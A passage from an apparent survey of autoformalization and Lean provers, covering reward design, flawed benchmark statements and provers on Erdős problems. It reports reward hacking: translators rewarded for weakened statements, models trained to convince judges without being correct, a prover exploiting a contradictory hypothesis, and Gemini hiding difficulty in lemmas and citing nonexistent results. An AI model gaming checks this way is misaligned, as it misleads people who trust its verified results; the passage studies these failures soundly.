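If a group contains a faithful translation that compiles, the sum ranks it first. But if every serious attempt fails both checks, an empty statement gets the highest reward in the group. FormaRL's product would give every attempt 0, so the model would learn nothing from that group.

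Partial credit is tempting because groups without a success are common. In *AuXSpec* (2026), which trains models to write program specifications, 37% of the larger model's groups and 47% of the smaller model's had no success. A reward with several stages produced usable differences in more than 86% of these groups, but it also created shortcuts, which the developers closed with separate rules.

Mathesis reports no collapse into empty statements, probably because training started from a strong translator. The base model, Kimina-Autoformalizer, already wrote statements that compiled for 83% of miniF2F's test problems on the first attempt. Training used about 32,000 problems, with 14 translations of each and a small penalty for moving away from the base model.

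The second stage uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better output in each pair. Both statements in a pair have passed the compiler and the semantic check, but the prover proved only one, and training favours that one. If the semantic check lets `cubes_weak` through, this stage rewards the translator for writing it instead of `cubes`.

The expanded version, *Mathesis* (Yu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), measures success with LeanScorer, a judge that compares the conditions and conclusion one by one and rejects any statement with a major discrepancy. These are the shares of problems with an accepted translation among six attempts:

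| Translator | miniF2F | Putnam | Gaokao-Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Autoformalizer | 91% | 10% | 49% |
| After GRPO | 95% | 25% | 67% |
| After GRPO and DPO | 96% | 30% | 71% |

Gaokao-Formal consists of 495 proof problems from China's university entrance examination.

Yu and colleagues tested whether DPO had weakened the statements. Lean experts reviewed translations of 100 problems, all of which had passed LeanScorer. The experts didn't know which translations came from before DPO, and they were told to reject weakened versions. The number of correct translations rose from 35 to 39 out of 50 on Gaokao-Formal and from 45 to 46 on miniF2F. These differences are too small to establish an improvement, but the results make widespread weakening unlikely.

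The average length of successful proofs also rose slightly, from 31.3 to 33.4 tactics on Gaokao-Formal. Yu and colleagues take this as further evidence against weakening. It is weak evidence, because the average leaves out problems that the prover couldn't solve. If weakening a hard problem made it solvable, its fairly long proof could raise the average.

Some statements became easier to prove for legitimate reasons. Before DPO, the translator expressed a factory's total profit as an integral, and the prover failed all 32 attempts. After DPO, the translator used ordinary algebra, and the prover succeeded 28 times. Feedback from a prover can remove needless complications like this one, as well as false statements.

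Rewarding provable statements can also conflict with literal translation. The FormaRL problem about a function with a constant imaginary part doesn't require the open set to be connected. Without that condition, the function can take a different constant value on each separate piece, so the claim that it is constant is false. A prover could prove only a corrected or weakened translation, but a judge that requires exactly the same conditions would reject a corrected one.

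*AIProver* (2026), which writes both theorems and proofs, tries to balance the two aims by comparing each theorem with a reference. A matched theorem earns 0.50 with an incomplete proof and 0.90 with a complete one, while a half-matched theorem earns 0.60 with a complete proof. If `cubes_weak` counts as a half-match, presumably because it follows from `cubes` but does not imply it, proving it earns more than stating `cubes` correctly and failing to prove it. Attempting `cubes` then has the higher expected reward only if the chance of completing the proof exceeds 25%, since 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.60. The reward may therefore still favour weakened statements on hard problems.

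### The judge as a target

A semantic judge blocks the most obvious shortcuts, but it also makes mistakes, and training rewards any wrong translation it accepts. In Huang and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3, the judge they mainly used for training, correctly rejected 93.53% of altered ProofNet statements. At that rate, if all four translations of a problem compile but are wrong, and the judge's errors are independent, the judge will accept at least one with probability 1 − 0.9353⁴, or about 23%. If it accepted only one, that translation would get an advantage of √3 (about 1.73), even though it is no more faithful than the others.

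As with Goedel-Prover's judge, the risk grows with more attempts. Huang and colleagues calculate that a smaller judge's rejection rate on ProofNet would fall from 79.68% to 16.25% with eight attempts per problem. They therefore didn't use the judge to choose among several candidates when they evaluated their translator, although it was still used this way in GRPO training.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics to write answers that a language model would accept without seeing a reference solution. The acceptance rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. Many of the wrong answers also convinced other judges, and 55% passed even when models from three families all had to agree. Zhou suppressed the models' reasoning, so the figures may not apply to stronger judges, but they show that using several judges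 is not a complete solution.

Evidence from Lean translators is mixed. Huang and colleagues reviewed 100 compiling statements from FormaRL by hand and accepted 38.8%, while the smaller judge model accepted 50.4%. For a translator not trained with FormaRL, the figures were 25.0% and 37.4%. The judge model's acceptance rate was about 12 percentage points too high in both cases, so they report no evidence of reward hacking.

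This comparison has a weakness, because the translator trained mainly against DeepSeek-V3 and the smaller judge was a different model. Other results in the paper partly address this. On ProofNet, a FormaRL model scored 26.68% under DeepSeek-V3 and 31.81% under the smaller judge, so the training judge did not inflate its score. But on the new textbook problems, its lead over the untrained comparison model was 2.4 points under the smaller judge and 0.3 under DeepSeek-V3.

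The results in Mathesis are less reassuring. Yu and colleagues tested LeanScorer on 98 Gaokao-Formal translations by another model, and 94% of the statements it accepted were correct. Experts later reviewed translations by the paper's own translator for Gaokao-Formal problems that had passed LeanScorer, and found only 70% correct before DPO and 78% after it. Training could cause such a drop by teaching the translator to make errors that the judge misses. But the samples were small and came from different translators, and the paper is inconsistent about whether LeanScorer or a simpler judge supplied the training reward.

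*Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (Shebzukhov, 2026) has a model translate the Lean statement back into English and rewards similarity to the original problem. A wrong Lean statement could still earn a high reward if the back-translator recognizes the problem from a theorem name or comment and reproduces the original wording regardless of what the Lean code means. FormaRL removes comments before the judge evaluates a translation, which prevents comments from being exploited this way.

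*ReForm* (2025) instead trains the translator to check its own drafts. It rewards a final statement that compiles and that a language model judges to be correct, and it also rewards accurate criticism along the way. The translator loses reward if it overlooks an error or reports one that isn't there. This may help it correct mistakes, but the final reward still depends on the language model's judgment.

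A judge's mistakes matter more as the translator improves. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of faithful translations and 95% of unfaithful ones. If half of 100 translations are faithful, it rejects on average 5 faithful and 47.5 unfaithful ones, so about 10% of its rejections are mistakes. If 90 are faithful, it rejects 9 faithful and 9.5 unfaithful ones, so nearly half are mistakes. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across eight translation systems. As mistakes make up more of the rejections, further training would increasingly reward the judge's preferences in wording.

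The study also shows why developers can't drop the judge. The system best at producing valid Lean wrote statements that compiled for 87.2% of 227 university-level problems, but two judges from different model families jointly accepted only 57.7%. Their combined verdict matched that of the majority of human reviewers in 91.5% of audited cases, and most of its errors were rejections of faithful statements.

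### Aristotle on 823 textbook problems

In *From 67% to 97%* (March 2026), the mathematician Igor Rivin reported an informal test of Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, on 823 problems from Pólya and Szegő's *Problems and Theorems in Analysis*. Aristotle had to write the formal statements as well as the proofs. It produced compiling files without `sorry` for 97.6% of the problems, but only 67.3% of its formalizations were judged correct. At least 30% of the problems therefore had an accepted file with a wrong or missing formalization.

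One problem is to prove that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any whole number of units in exactly one way, using both pans of a scale. Aristotle proved a weaker statement, which says that a way exists but leaves out the claim that there is only one.

Another problem concerns the number of non-negative integer solutions of ax + by = n, where a and b have no common factor. This number is either n/(ab) rounded down or one more than that. Aristotle defined the number of solutions and proved some supporting results, but its code broke off before stating the main theorem. Comparator would detect a missing theorem if it had a trusted statement to look for, but when the system writes its own statement, somebody has to supply the trusted one separately.

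Rivin doesn't explain how the Aristotle formalizations were judged. Three days earlier, *Polya-Szego Lean 4 Formalization Benchmark* (igorrivin, 2026) used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge in a test on problems from the same book, so a language model probably judged the Aristotle formalizations too. Claude marked one of Gemini's translations as only partly correct, although Rivin considers it mathematically equivalent to the problem. If the Aristotle test used the same standard, some of the reported errors may be faithful statements in an unexpected form.

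The scores also depend on the source texts and on how missing answers are counted. In the earlier test, 64 of 317 problems had corrupted text or mismatched solutions. GPT-5.4 scored 38.3% on the clean problems because 122 of its 222 answers were missing and counted as failures. Of the 100 answers it returned, 85 were correct, close to the 85.2% that Rivin reports for it in the later test. Rivin uses the later results to promote a competing system, which scored 97.4%.

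The test doesn't show that training caused Aristotle's errors. It doesn't compare Aristotle before and after reinforcement learning, and general-purpose language models in the same test scored from 16.1% to 85.2%. Omitting part of a theorem is a common translation error even without a reward for proofs, and an output limit may have cut off the unfinished code.

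## What happened to benchmark scores when statements were corrected, 2025 and 2026

Flawed statements in a benchmark distort the solve rates that developers publish. When reviewers corrected miniF2F, the test scores of five provers fell by a net 5 to 10 percentage points. The provers no longer solved some problems that had been too easy, but they solved a few that had been impossible. They also failed some problems because the corrected statements use different notation, a change that had little to do with errors.

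miniF2F consists of 488 problems from school competitions, Olympiads and textbooks, half for validation and half for testing. PutnamBench draws on six decades of the Putnam competition. ProverBench, which DeepSeek released with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in April 2025, has 15 problems from a US school competition and 310 from textbooks and tutorials.

### Axioms in ProverBench

Soon after the release, Rute (2025), in *ProverBench*, a thread on the Lean community's chat forum, predicted that many of the new statements would be impossible or trivially true. Other Lean users found such errors within hours. The most damaging was the use of axioms, which Alex Meiburg found in about a third of the problems. In this one, shown here with different names, T is a function that respects addition:

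```lean
variable (T : ℤ × ℤ →+ ℤ)

axiom first_value : T (1, 0) = 3
axiom second_value : T (0, 1) = -5

lemma formula_for_T (a b : ℤ) : T (a, b) = 3 * a - 5 * b := by sorry
```

The problem is to find a formula, given two values of one particular function T. In the Lean file, however, each value is stated as an axiom about every such function, including the one that is always 0. The first axiom therefore implies 0 = 3, and Eric Wieser derived a contradiction from it in one line. A prover that is allowed to use the axioms can prove anything in this file. If the checking software allows only Lean's three standard axioms, the lemma has no acceptable proof, because it is false without the two values. Turning the axioms into hypotheses of the lemma would fix both faults.

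Niels Voss looked at three consecutive number theory problems and found faults in all of them. One was already false in English. Another claims that 4kxy − 1 never divides xᵐ + yⁿ, but the Lean version replaces xᵐ + yⁿ with z, a letter the translator had not properly declared. By default, Lean treats such a letter as a new variable that can take any value. This makes the statement false, because when k, x and y are 1 and z is 3, 4kxy − 1 equals 3 and divides z. Thomas Zhu recommended turning this default off for machine translations.

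Voss's third problem concerns the product of k² + 1 for k from 1 to p − 1, where p is prime. The Lean version doesn't account for p = 2. Its product also runs from k = 0 to p − 2, so for p = 7 the stated remainder is 4, but that product leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

Rute was surprised that DeepSeek had not applied the contradiction filter from its first prover to its own benchmark, ProverBench. In March 2026, *LongCat-Flash-Prover* reported a score of 70.8% on ProverBench. Nobody can tell how much real mathematics that score reflects without knowing which version of the statements Meituan used and how it treated the axioms.

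Nobody appears to have published a count of wrong statements in PutnamBench. Its maintainers found the known errors by reading the statements of problems reported as solved. They removed 2 of the 49 solutions that Ren and colleagues reported for their large model and 1 of the 8 reported for Goedel-Prover. These corrections lowered the solve rates by only 0.3 and 0.2 percentage points, but removed 4% and 12.5% of the reported solutions. Checking only solved problems reveals statements that are too easy but misses false ones, because a prover never solves them.

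### A contradiction from 1/4

The miniF2F test problem mathd_algebra_275 shows that even a small error can be damaging. In English, the problem is to show that if (⁴√11)^(3x−3) = 1/5, then (⁴√11)^(6x+2) = 121/25. The intended solution is to square the given equation, which gives (⁴√11)^(6x−6) = 1/25, and then multiply both sides by (⁴√11)⁸ = 11² = 121.

Until May 2025 the version of miniF2F that Kimina-Prover's developers maintained had this statement:

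```lean
theorem mathd_algebra_275 (x : ℝ)
    (h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5) :
    ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (6 * x + 2) = 121 / 25 := by sorry
```

Lean takes the exponent 1/4 to be a division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0. The fourth root of 11 thus becomes 11⁰, or 1. Every power of 1 is 1, so hypothesis h says that 1 = 1/5. The statement is vacuous, and one tactic, which simplifies the numbers in h, proves it:

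```lean
  norm_num at h
```

The correction is to mark the exponent as a real number:

```lean
theorem mathd_algebra_275 (x : ℝ)
    (h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4 : ℝ)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5) :
    ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4 : ℝ)) ^ (6 * x + 2) = 121 / 25 := by sorry
```

The one-line proof no longer works, because h is now an ordinary equation with a solution.

Zhu reported that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved the flawed version by using its contradiction, while Kimina-Prover failed to solve it. DeepSeek's proof used `exfalso`, a tactic that replaces the goal with `False`. This step helps only if the hypotheses contradict one another, so the model probably didn't find the contradiction by chance during routine simplification. Zhu suggested that the model "may have learned to recognize and exploit some formalization errors" during reinforcement learning.

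The company Harmonic had already fixed the error in its own version of miniF2F, but few researchers used that version because it divides the problems differently between validation and testing. Google DeepMind maintains another version, which puts the source's wording next to each Lean statement to make misformalizations easier to find.

### A full review of miniF2F

Ospanov and colleagues compared every Lean statement in miniF2F with its English problem by hand. They corrected more than 300 statements, wrote a formal proof for each problem, and sorted the most serious errors into three groups.

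| Group | Test | Validation |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified | 40 | 48 |
| Excessively simplified | 45 | 36 |
| Unprovable | 13 | 3 |

Together these make up 185 of the 488 problems, or 38%.

The oversimplified statements have a substantially different goal. The unprovable statements are mostly false because of a misplaced bracket or the wrong library function. In one, the hypothesis is r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3 and the goal is to prove that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778. School mathematics gives a negative number a negative cube root, but Mathlib's power function gives it a positive value, half the cube root of its absolute value. Some negative r therefore satisfies the hypothesis but makes r³ + 1/r³ negative.

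Rute had thought corrections might raise scores, guessing that miniF2F contained more false statements than vacuous ones. He did not account for weakened statements, which turned out to be by far the largest class, with 169 simplified statements compared with 16 unprovable ones.

Ospanov and colleagues released two corrected versions. In the first, which they call v2s, each Lean statement matches its English problem and includes the answer. The second, v2c, restores the original competition wording. The prover often has to find the answer itself or choose among several options. These are the solve rates on the test problems, with 32 attempts each:

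| Prover | Original | Corrected (v2s) | Competition wording (v2c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 50.0% | 41.0% | 38.1% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 58.2% | 48.4% | 46.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | 65.2% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4% | 68.1% | 64.4% |
| Goedel-V2 | 82.0% | 74.2% | 72.5% |

The first two columns are the better measure of inflation, because v2c also changes the task. The errors affected the provers' scores but not their ranking, which is the same in every column.

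More recent scores also depend on the version of the test set. Of the 244 statements in the original, 13 are unprovable, so no prover could legitimately score above 94.7% on it. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* reports 97.1%, which is possible only if Meituan used a version in which at least six of those 13 statements had been repaired.

### Losses and gains

Ospanov and colleagues also report how many problems each prover solved in each group before and after correction. Converting the overall percentages into numbers of problems shows where the test scores changed:

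| Prover | Simplified (40) | Excessively simplified (45) | Unprovable (13) | All others (146) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | −6 | −11 | +4 | −9 | −22 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | −6 | −20 | +4 | −2 | −24 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-7B | −6 | −9 | +5 | −5 | −15 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | −7 | −10 | +5 | −1 | −13 |
| Goedel-V2 | −4 | −6 | +8 | −17 | −19 |

For DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, the simplified and excessively simplified statements had raised the score by 7.0 percentage points, and the unprovable ones had lowered it by 2.0. The two effects partly cancelled, as the earlier formula for the reported solve rate predicts. Across the five provers, the simplified statements of both kinds had added 4 to 11 points, and the unprovable ones had subtracted 2 or 3.

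Goedel-V2 is an exception, because it lost 17 of its 19 problems outside the three groups, on statements that were neither much too easy nor impossible. This test result is hard to explain, since the three groups account for each prover's total on the validation problems to within two problems. Ospanov and colleagues changed many statements outside the three groups, and Goedel-V2 may have been better adapted to the old wording. Random variation between runs or a mistake in the published table could also have contributed.

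Familiarity with the old wording is a plausible explanation because translation models showed a similar pattern. Two specialized translators became less accurate on the corrected problems, while the general-purpose model o4-mini improved. Ospanov and colleagues suspect that the specialized models had seen the original benchmark in training.

### Corrections that are not about errors

Some of the losses come from problems whose original statements were arguably correct. One problem in the excessively simplified group asks for the distance between the two points where the curve y = x² meets the line x + y = 1. The original statement takes two different solutions, (a, b) and (c, d), and states that √((a − c)² + (b − d)²) = √10. The new statement defines the curve and the line as sets of points in a Euclidean plane and uses Mathlib's distance function. The mathematics is nearly the same, but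 the prover has to handle more of Mathlib.

In one simplified problem about logarithms, the original statement writes log₂ 80 as log 80 / log 2, and the new version uses Mathlib's function for logarithms to any base. Mathlib defines that function as this quotient, so one step turns the new statement into the old one. All three provers that Ospanov and colleagues tried on the new version failed. This shows a weakness in the provers, but the original statement represented the problem correctly.

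Experts also disagree about what a faithful statement should include. Ospanov and colleagues count a problem as simplified if it assumes that an equation's denominators are nonzero when the competition didn't say so. Joseph Myers, who formalizes Olympiad problems in Lean, adds such assumptions unless they are sufficiently obvious, because ordinary mathematics doesn't share Lean's convention for division by zero. Leaving them out can make a problem harder in Lean than on paper. Another participant in the ProverBench thread couldn't get DeepSeek's model to prove a miniF2F equation with nested fractions, and attributed this to the extra cases in which a denominator is zero.

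Other simplifications do inflate scores. One problem asks for the maximum of an expression in three non-negative integers whose sum is 12. The original formal statement only requires a proof that the expression is at most 112, so the prover never has to show that it reaches 112. In problem 6 of the 1981 Olympiad, contestants had to determine one value of a function that grows extremely fast. Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out that the Lean version only requires a rule for getting from one value to the next.

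The provers' scores therefore probably exaggerate their ability by less than the 4 to 11 points that weakened statements added. A stricter measure counts only proofs that establish the intended theorem. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 37 excessively simplified statements in the original test set. If those proofs don't count, its score falls from 73% to 58%, even though it could prove many of the corrected versions when given them.

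The difference is even larger when a system starts from the English problem. Ospanov and colleagues combined Kimina's translator with DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, and the combined system produced accepted proofs for 69.7% of the test problems. Without credit for excessively simplified statements, the rate was 40.2%. With the corrected English problems, the two rates were 63.5% and 60.2%. Most of the gap had come from the benchmark's English text, which often omitted conditions or answers, rather than from the translator or the prover.

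### What 4,833 findings mean

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited miniF2F, ProverBench, ProofNet, FormalMATH and CombiBench with automated checkers and reported 4,833 findings. Most are warnings that the checker couldn't rule out an expression behaving unexpectedly in Lean, so the total is not a count of wrong statements. For example, if a statement contains a/b, the checker tries to prove from the hypotheses that b is not zero, and reports a finding if it can't.

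One statement can cause several findings. The total also counts findings separately for each of 13 versions of the five benchmarks, including seven versions of miniF2F. Two of the miniF2F versions contain the same Lean statements in a different order, so the same 74 findings appear twice. FormalMATH accounts for 3,250 of the total.

Of 55 ProverBench warnings that the researchers checked by hand, 42 correctly identified a missing safeguard, but a missing safeguard does not necessarily change whether the theorem is true or how hard it is. The two corrected versions of miniF2F have 181 and 193 findings, more than the 135 in the widely used version they were meant to improve on. Removing assumptions about non-zero denominators, as Ospanov and colleagues did, can create new warnings.

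The researchers class 398 findings as mechanically certified. Half of these, 199, are axioms in ProverBench, including two from the problem about T. For these, certification means only that the file contains an axiom. Some of the axioms state the result of an earlier part of the same problem, which may well be true. Another 79 findings are counterexamples, which prove that a statement is false, and most of the rest are presumably contradictory hypotheses.

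The number of certified errors is also a poor estimate of how many errors a benchmark contains. The checkers certified 13 errors in an early Lean 4 version of miniF2F and 6 in a later one, whereas Ospanov and colleagues' manual review put 185 statements in its three groups. Like the disproof and contradiction checks described earlier, the checkers don't use the English problem, so they miss weakened statements. Language models can compare the formal statement with the English problem, but they report many errors that don't exist. On 92 problems with known labels, the most accurate model found 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were real.

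Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran a small test of how the certified errors affect scores. They corrected 20 unprovable statements from four benchmarks, after which DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. The scores could only rise, because neither prover could have solved any of the original statements. The researchers also report that provers solve fewer problems in ProofNet#, a corrected version of ProofNet, than in the original, but they give no figures. Their paper therefore supports the claim that some errors lower scores and others raise them, but the miniF2F review is much better evidence of how large these effects are.

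### ProofGate's combined score

Checks on statements and checks on proofs can also be combined. In 2026 Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, in *ProofGate*, applied four checks to the published proofs of three provers:

- the axioms that each proof depends on
- a list of forbidden tactics
- a search for counterexamples, using the negated statement
- a score for how closely the Lean statement matches the English one

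A proof that passes all four counts towards a single figure called Faithful-Pass.

The audit found no `sorry` in any of 635 miniF2F proofs, 438 by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 by Kimina-Prover. Under the strictest rules, all of DeepSeek's proofs passed, but 11 of Kimina's failed because they use `native_decide` and so depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. DeepSeek had originally published 439 proofs, but Lean users found in 2025 that one was unfinished, and DeepSeek withdrew it before the audit. The audit could not check the third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, because its released files contain only the benchmark statements, each ending in `sorry`.

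The proofs were therefore almost entirely sound, but the statements were less reliable. The matching score marked 15.2% of the DeepSeek test items as misaligned. This score comes from a model that measures how similar two texts are, and such a model can easily miss a small but decisive change. For example, the two versions of mathd_algebra_275 differ only in the type of an exponent.

Yang and colleagues note that 15.2% is within 1.2 points of a rate that human experts found for *ReForm*. But two methods can flag the same share of problems without flagging the same problems. If each flagged 15% at random, both would flag only about 2% of all problems. Comparing the results problem by problem would be more informative.

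Searching for counterexamples adds little here, because a statement with a valid proof has none. As with DeepSeek's search for disproofs, trying to prove the negated conclusion from the same hypotheses could still reveal contradictory hypotheses, but not weakened statements.

Faithful-Pass can show that a published solve rate needs checking, but not why, because a sound proof that uses `native_decide` lowers the score by as much as a two-line proof of a vacuous statement. It also does not measure how a prover came to produce either proof.

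### Exploitation or easier problems?

The drop on corrected statements doesn't show that provers had learned to exploit the old ones. A prover that hadn't learned to do this would also solve fewer problems once the corrections made them harder. Many of the simplified statements also contain no loophole to exploit. For example, proving that an expression is at most 112 takes ordinary algebra, but less of it than the corrected statement requires.

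The five provers show no clear trend towards more exploitation. If newer provers depended more on flaws, their scores should fall further when the statements are corrected. But on the excessively simplified test problems, Goedel-Prover-SFT lost 44 percentage points and the much stronger Goedel-V2 lost 13, while DeepSeek's two provers lost 24 and 22. This is only weak evidence against learned exploitation, because a stronger prover can solve more of the corrected problems legitimately, which would hide a dependence on flaws.

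Developers often train on the validation problems, so a prover that had memorized proofs of the flawed versions should lose more points on those than on the test problems when the statements are corrected. In the excessively simplified group, scores fell as expected, by an average of 39 points on validation problems and 25 on test problems. But in the simplified group, they fell by an average of only 6 points on validation problems and 15 on test problems. Differences between the problems themselves could explain both results.

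DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proof of mathd_algebra_275 is better evidence, because it exploits a flaw and doesn't seem to do so by chance. It shows that the trained prover can detect contradictory hypotheses. It doesn't show that the prover learned to do this from flawed statements, because proofs by contradiction are also a normal part of mathematics. Kimina-Prover, also trained with reinforcement learning, missed the same contradiction. One problem and two provers are too few to separate the effect of training from differences in data, model size or the number of attempts.

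A selection effect is enough to explain the audit results, without assuming that provers learned to exploit wrongly formalized statements. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B originally solved 86% of the 85 simplified and excessively simplified test statements and 73% of the 146 others, as expected if the first group is easier.

The 169 simplified and excessively simplified statements, paired with their corrected versions, are still close to the test set needed for the experiment proposed earlier. Researchers would have to remove the pairs that differ only in notation. They would also have to remove the validation problems when testing any prover that had trained on them. The published scores cover only fully trained provers, so they cannot show what reinforcement learning changed.

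## Provers set on open problems, late 2025 to 2026

An expert who formalizes a competition problem can test the formal statement by proving it, because the solution is known. Nobody can do this for an open conjecture, so the first proof or refutation that Lean accepts is also the first real test of the formal statement. That proof or refutation may succeed only because the conjecture was formalized incorrectly.

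From late 2025, researchers ran strong provers on hundreds of open conjectures. Here the pressure to exploit flaws in the formal statements comes from search rather than training. A system makes many attempts at one statement and stops when Lean accepts one, so an attempt that exploits a flaw can end the search just as a real proof would, even if training never favoured such exploits.

Errors that make a formal statement too weak or too strong both matter, because these systems may either prove a conjecture or refute it. If `cubes_false`, which lacks the positivity hypotheses, were set as an open problem, a prover would quickly refute it and appear to have refuted Fermat's Last Theorem.

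### Erdős problem 124

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than 1,200 problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. Erdős stated some of them ambiguously, and according to Quanta Magazine (2026), Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave Aristotle, Harmonic's prover, the Lean statement of problem 124 from *Formal Conjectures*, and it found a proof within hours.

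The problem starts with several different number bases, each at least 3. The fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each base d, must add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. For each base, one picks a number whose digits in that base are all 0 or 1, and then adds up these numbers. Erdős asked whether such sums include every sufficiently large whole number. In Lean, the claim can take this form:

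```lean
theorem easy_124 (k : ℕ) (d : Fin k → ℕ) (hd : ∀ i, 2 ≤ d i)
    (hs : 1 ≤ ∑ i, (1 : ℚ) / (d i - 1)) (n : ℕ) :
    ∃ a : Fin k → ℕ, (∀ i, ((d i).digits (a i)).toFinset ⊆ {0, 1}) ∧
      n = ∑ i, a i := by sorry
```

This version is slightly stronger than the question because it covers every n and allows base 2 and repeated bases. In Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Alexeev also called the formal statement a faithful version of "(a strengthening of)" the conjecture on the website.

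The proof is short. A number whose digits in base d are all 0 or 1 is a sum of different powers of d, so the question is which numbers are sums of entries from a combined list of powers. For 3, 4 and 7, this list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. By a known result called Brown's criterion, if a list starts with 1 and each later entry is at most 1 more than the sum of all the entries before it, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries, each used at most once.

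To check the condition, let u be the next entry. For each base d, let dᵉ be the smallest power not yet listed, so dᵉ ≥ u. The powers of d already listed sum to (dᵉ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (u − 1)/(d − 1). Since the fractions 1/(d − 1) sum to at least 1, the total over all bases is at least u − 1, as the criterion requires.

This argument needs the 1s at the start of the list, which are the zeroth powers of the bases. In a 1996 paper with Burr, Graham and Li, Erdős had asked a harder question, in which the sums must exclude the zeroth powers, and possibly more of the lowest powers, and the bases must have no common factor. For 3, 4 and 7, the list then begins 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, so 1, 2, 5, 6, 8 and 15 can't be written as sums and Brown's criterion doesn't apply. Erdős left this restriction out of two problem collections in 1997, which made the problem an easy consequence of a known result.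 Apparently nobody noticed until Aristotle proved it.

### Solved, or wrongly stated?

Bloom assessed the result in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread on the Lean community's chat forum. He confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this version of the question in at least one source. But he judged it about as hard as a mathematics competition problem, and the proof appeared to him to have no bearing on the harder version. Thirty years without a solution was weak evidence of difficulty, since Bloom himself had listed the problem without trying to solve it. He also suspected that the problem had appeared in a competition, in which case a solution could have been in Aristotle's training data.

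Before Bloom's assessment, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had asked for two checks "before everyone goes crazy". Somebody who knew the Erdős problems should confirm the formal statement, and somebody should search the literature for an earlier solution. If the result passed both checks, Buzzard would consider it a very rare event. He had also noticed that something seemed wrong with the Lean statement.

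That was probably the unintended extra hypothesis that *Formal Conjectures* later acknowledged. It made the Lean statement weaker than the text on the website, but Aristotle's proof didn't use it, so removing it left the problem just as easy. The other flaw was in the 1997 source itself. A faithful translation of that wording would still have produced the easy theorem, and a language-model judge comparing the two would have had no discrepancy to flag.

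Whether Aristotle's proof is a statement exploit therefore depends on what Erdős meant. Bloom thought Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it, but called this pure speculation. The 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument, so its authors may have overlooked it, in which case Erdős could have meant the 1997 question as written. Joseph Myers concluded in the thread that there is no clear division between solved and unsolved problems. A problem as literally stated may be much easier than intended, and mathematicians can then reformulate it to keep the idea and exclude the easy argument.

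### AlphaProof Nexus and 353 conjectures

Myers also suggested testing an AI on everything in *Formal Conjectures* and reporting the successes, the failures and the misformalized statements it exposed. Two months later, Google DeepMind ran a similar test of its system AlphaProof Nexus on all 353 Erdős statements then in the collection. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and its results.

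In AlphaProof Nexus, copies of the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro edit a Lean file and receive error messages from the compiler. They can change only the marked parts of the file, which don't include the conjecture. They can also send smaller goals to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a refutation or a failure. A cheaper model ranks the unfinished attempts, and the search continues mostly from the better ones. AlphaProof ran in a search mode that uses little compute, without the reinforcement learning on variants that it had used at the 2024 Olympiad.

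On problems that the system failed to solve, the ranking often favored attempts that put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma restating the theorem. Other highly ranked attempts cited known results that didn't exist. The model kept hiding the difficulty in lemmas even when told not to. Lean's checks kept these attempts from counting as proofs because each still contained a `sorry`, but they would not catch a proof that exploits a wrong statement, which contains no `sorry`.

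The system resolved 9 of the 353 statements. After each success, experts on the team compared the Lean statement with the original conjecture. Tsoukalas and colleagues write that the system identified several misformalizations but don't say how many, so the share of false successes is unknown. They describe two cases in detail, and in both the misformalization involves the word "density".

The natural density of a set of whole numbers is the limit, as N grows, of the fraction of the numbers from 1 to N that are in the set. This limit doesn't always exist. For example, the fraction of numbers that begin with the digit 1 keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9, so the set of these numbers has a lower density of 1/9 and an upper density of 5/9, but no natural density. A claim that a set has positive natural density can therefore be false just because the limit doesn't exist.

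Problem 125 concerns the set of all sums a + b, where a has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and b has only the digits 0 and 1 in base 4. The question is whether this set has positive density. The system first resolved the version with natural density. After the question was amended to use lower density, the system resolved that version too, by showing that the lower density is 0.

Problem 741(i) is whether every set A whose sums of two elements have positive density can be split into two parts that each have the same property. The system refuted this for natural density and then proved it for upper density. According to *FrontierMath Erdős*, the question is still open for lower density. The English sentence therefore has a false reading, a true reading and an unresolved one, and comparing formalizations with that sentence alone cannot show which is faithful.

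The nine faithful statements counted as solved come from seven problems, and *FrontierMath Erdős* classifies only four of those problems as unambiguously resolved. The resolution of problem 741 depends on the meaning of density. The system settled two of the three parts of problem 12, and for problem 138 it settled only a variant that Erdős had also posed.

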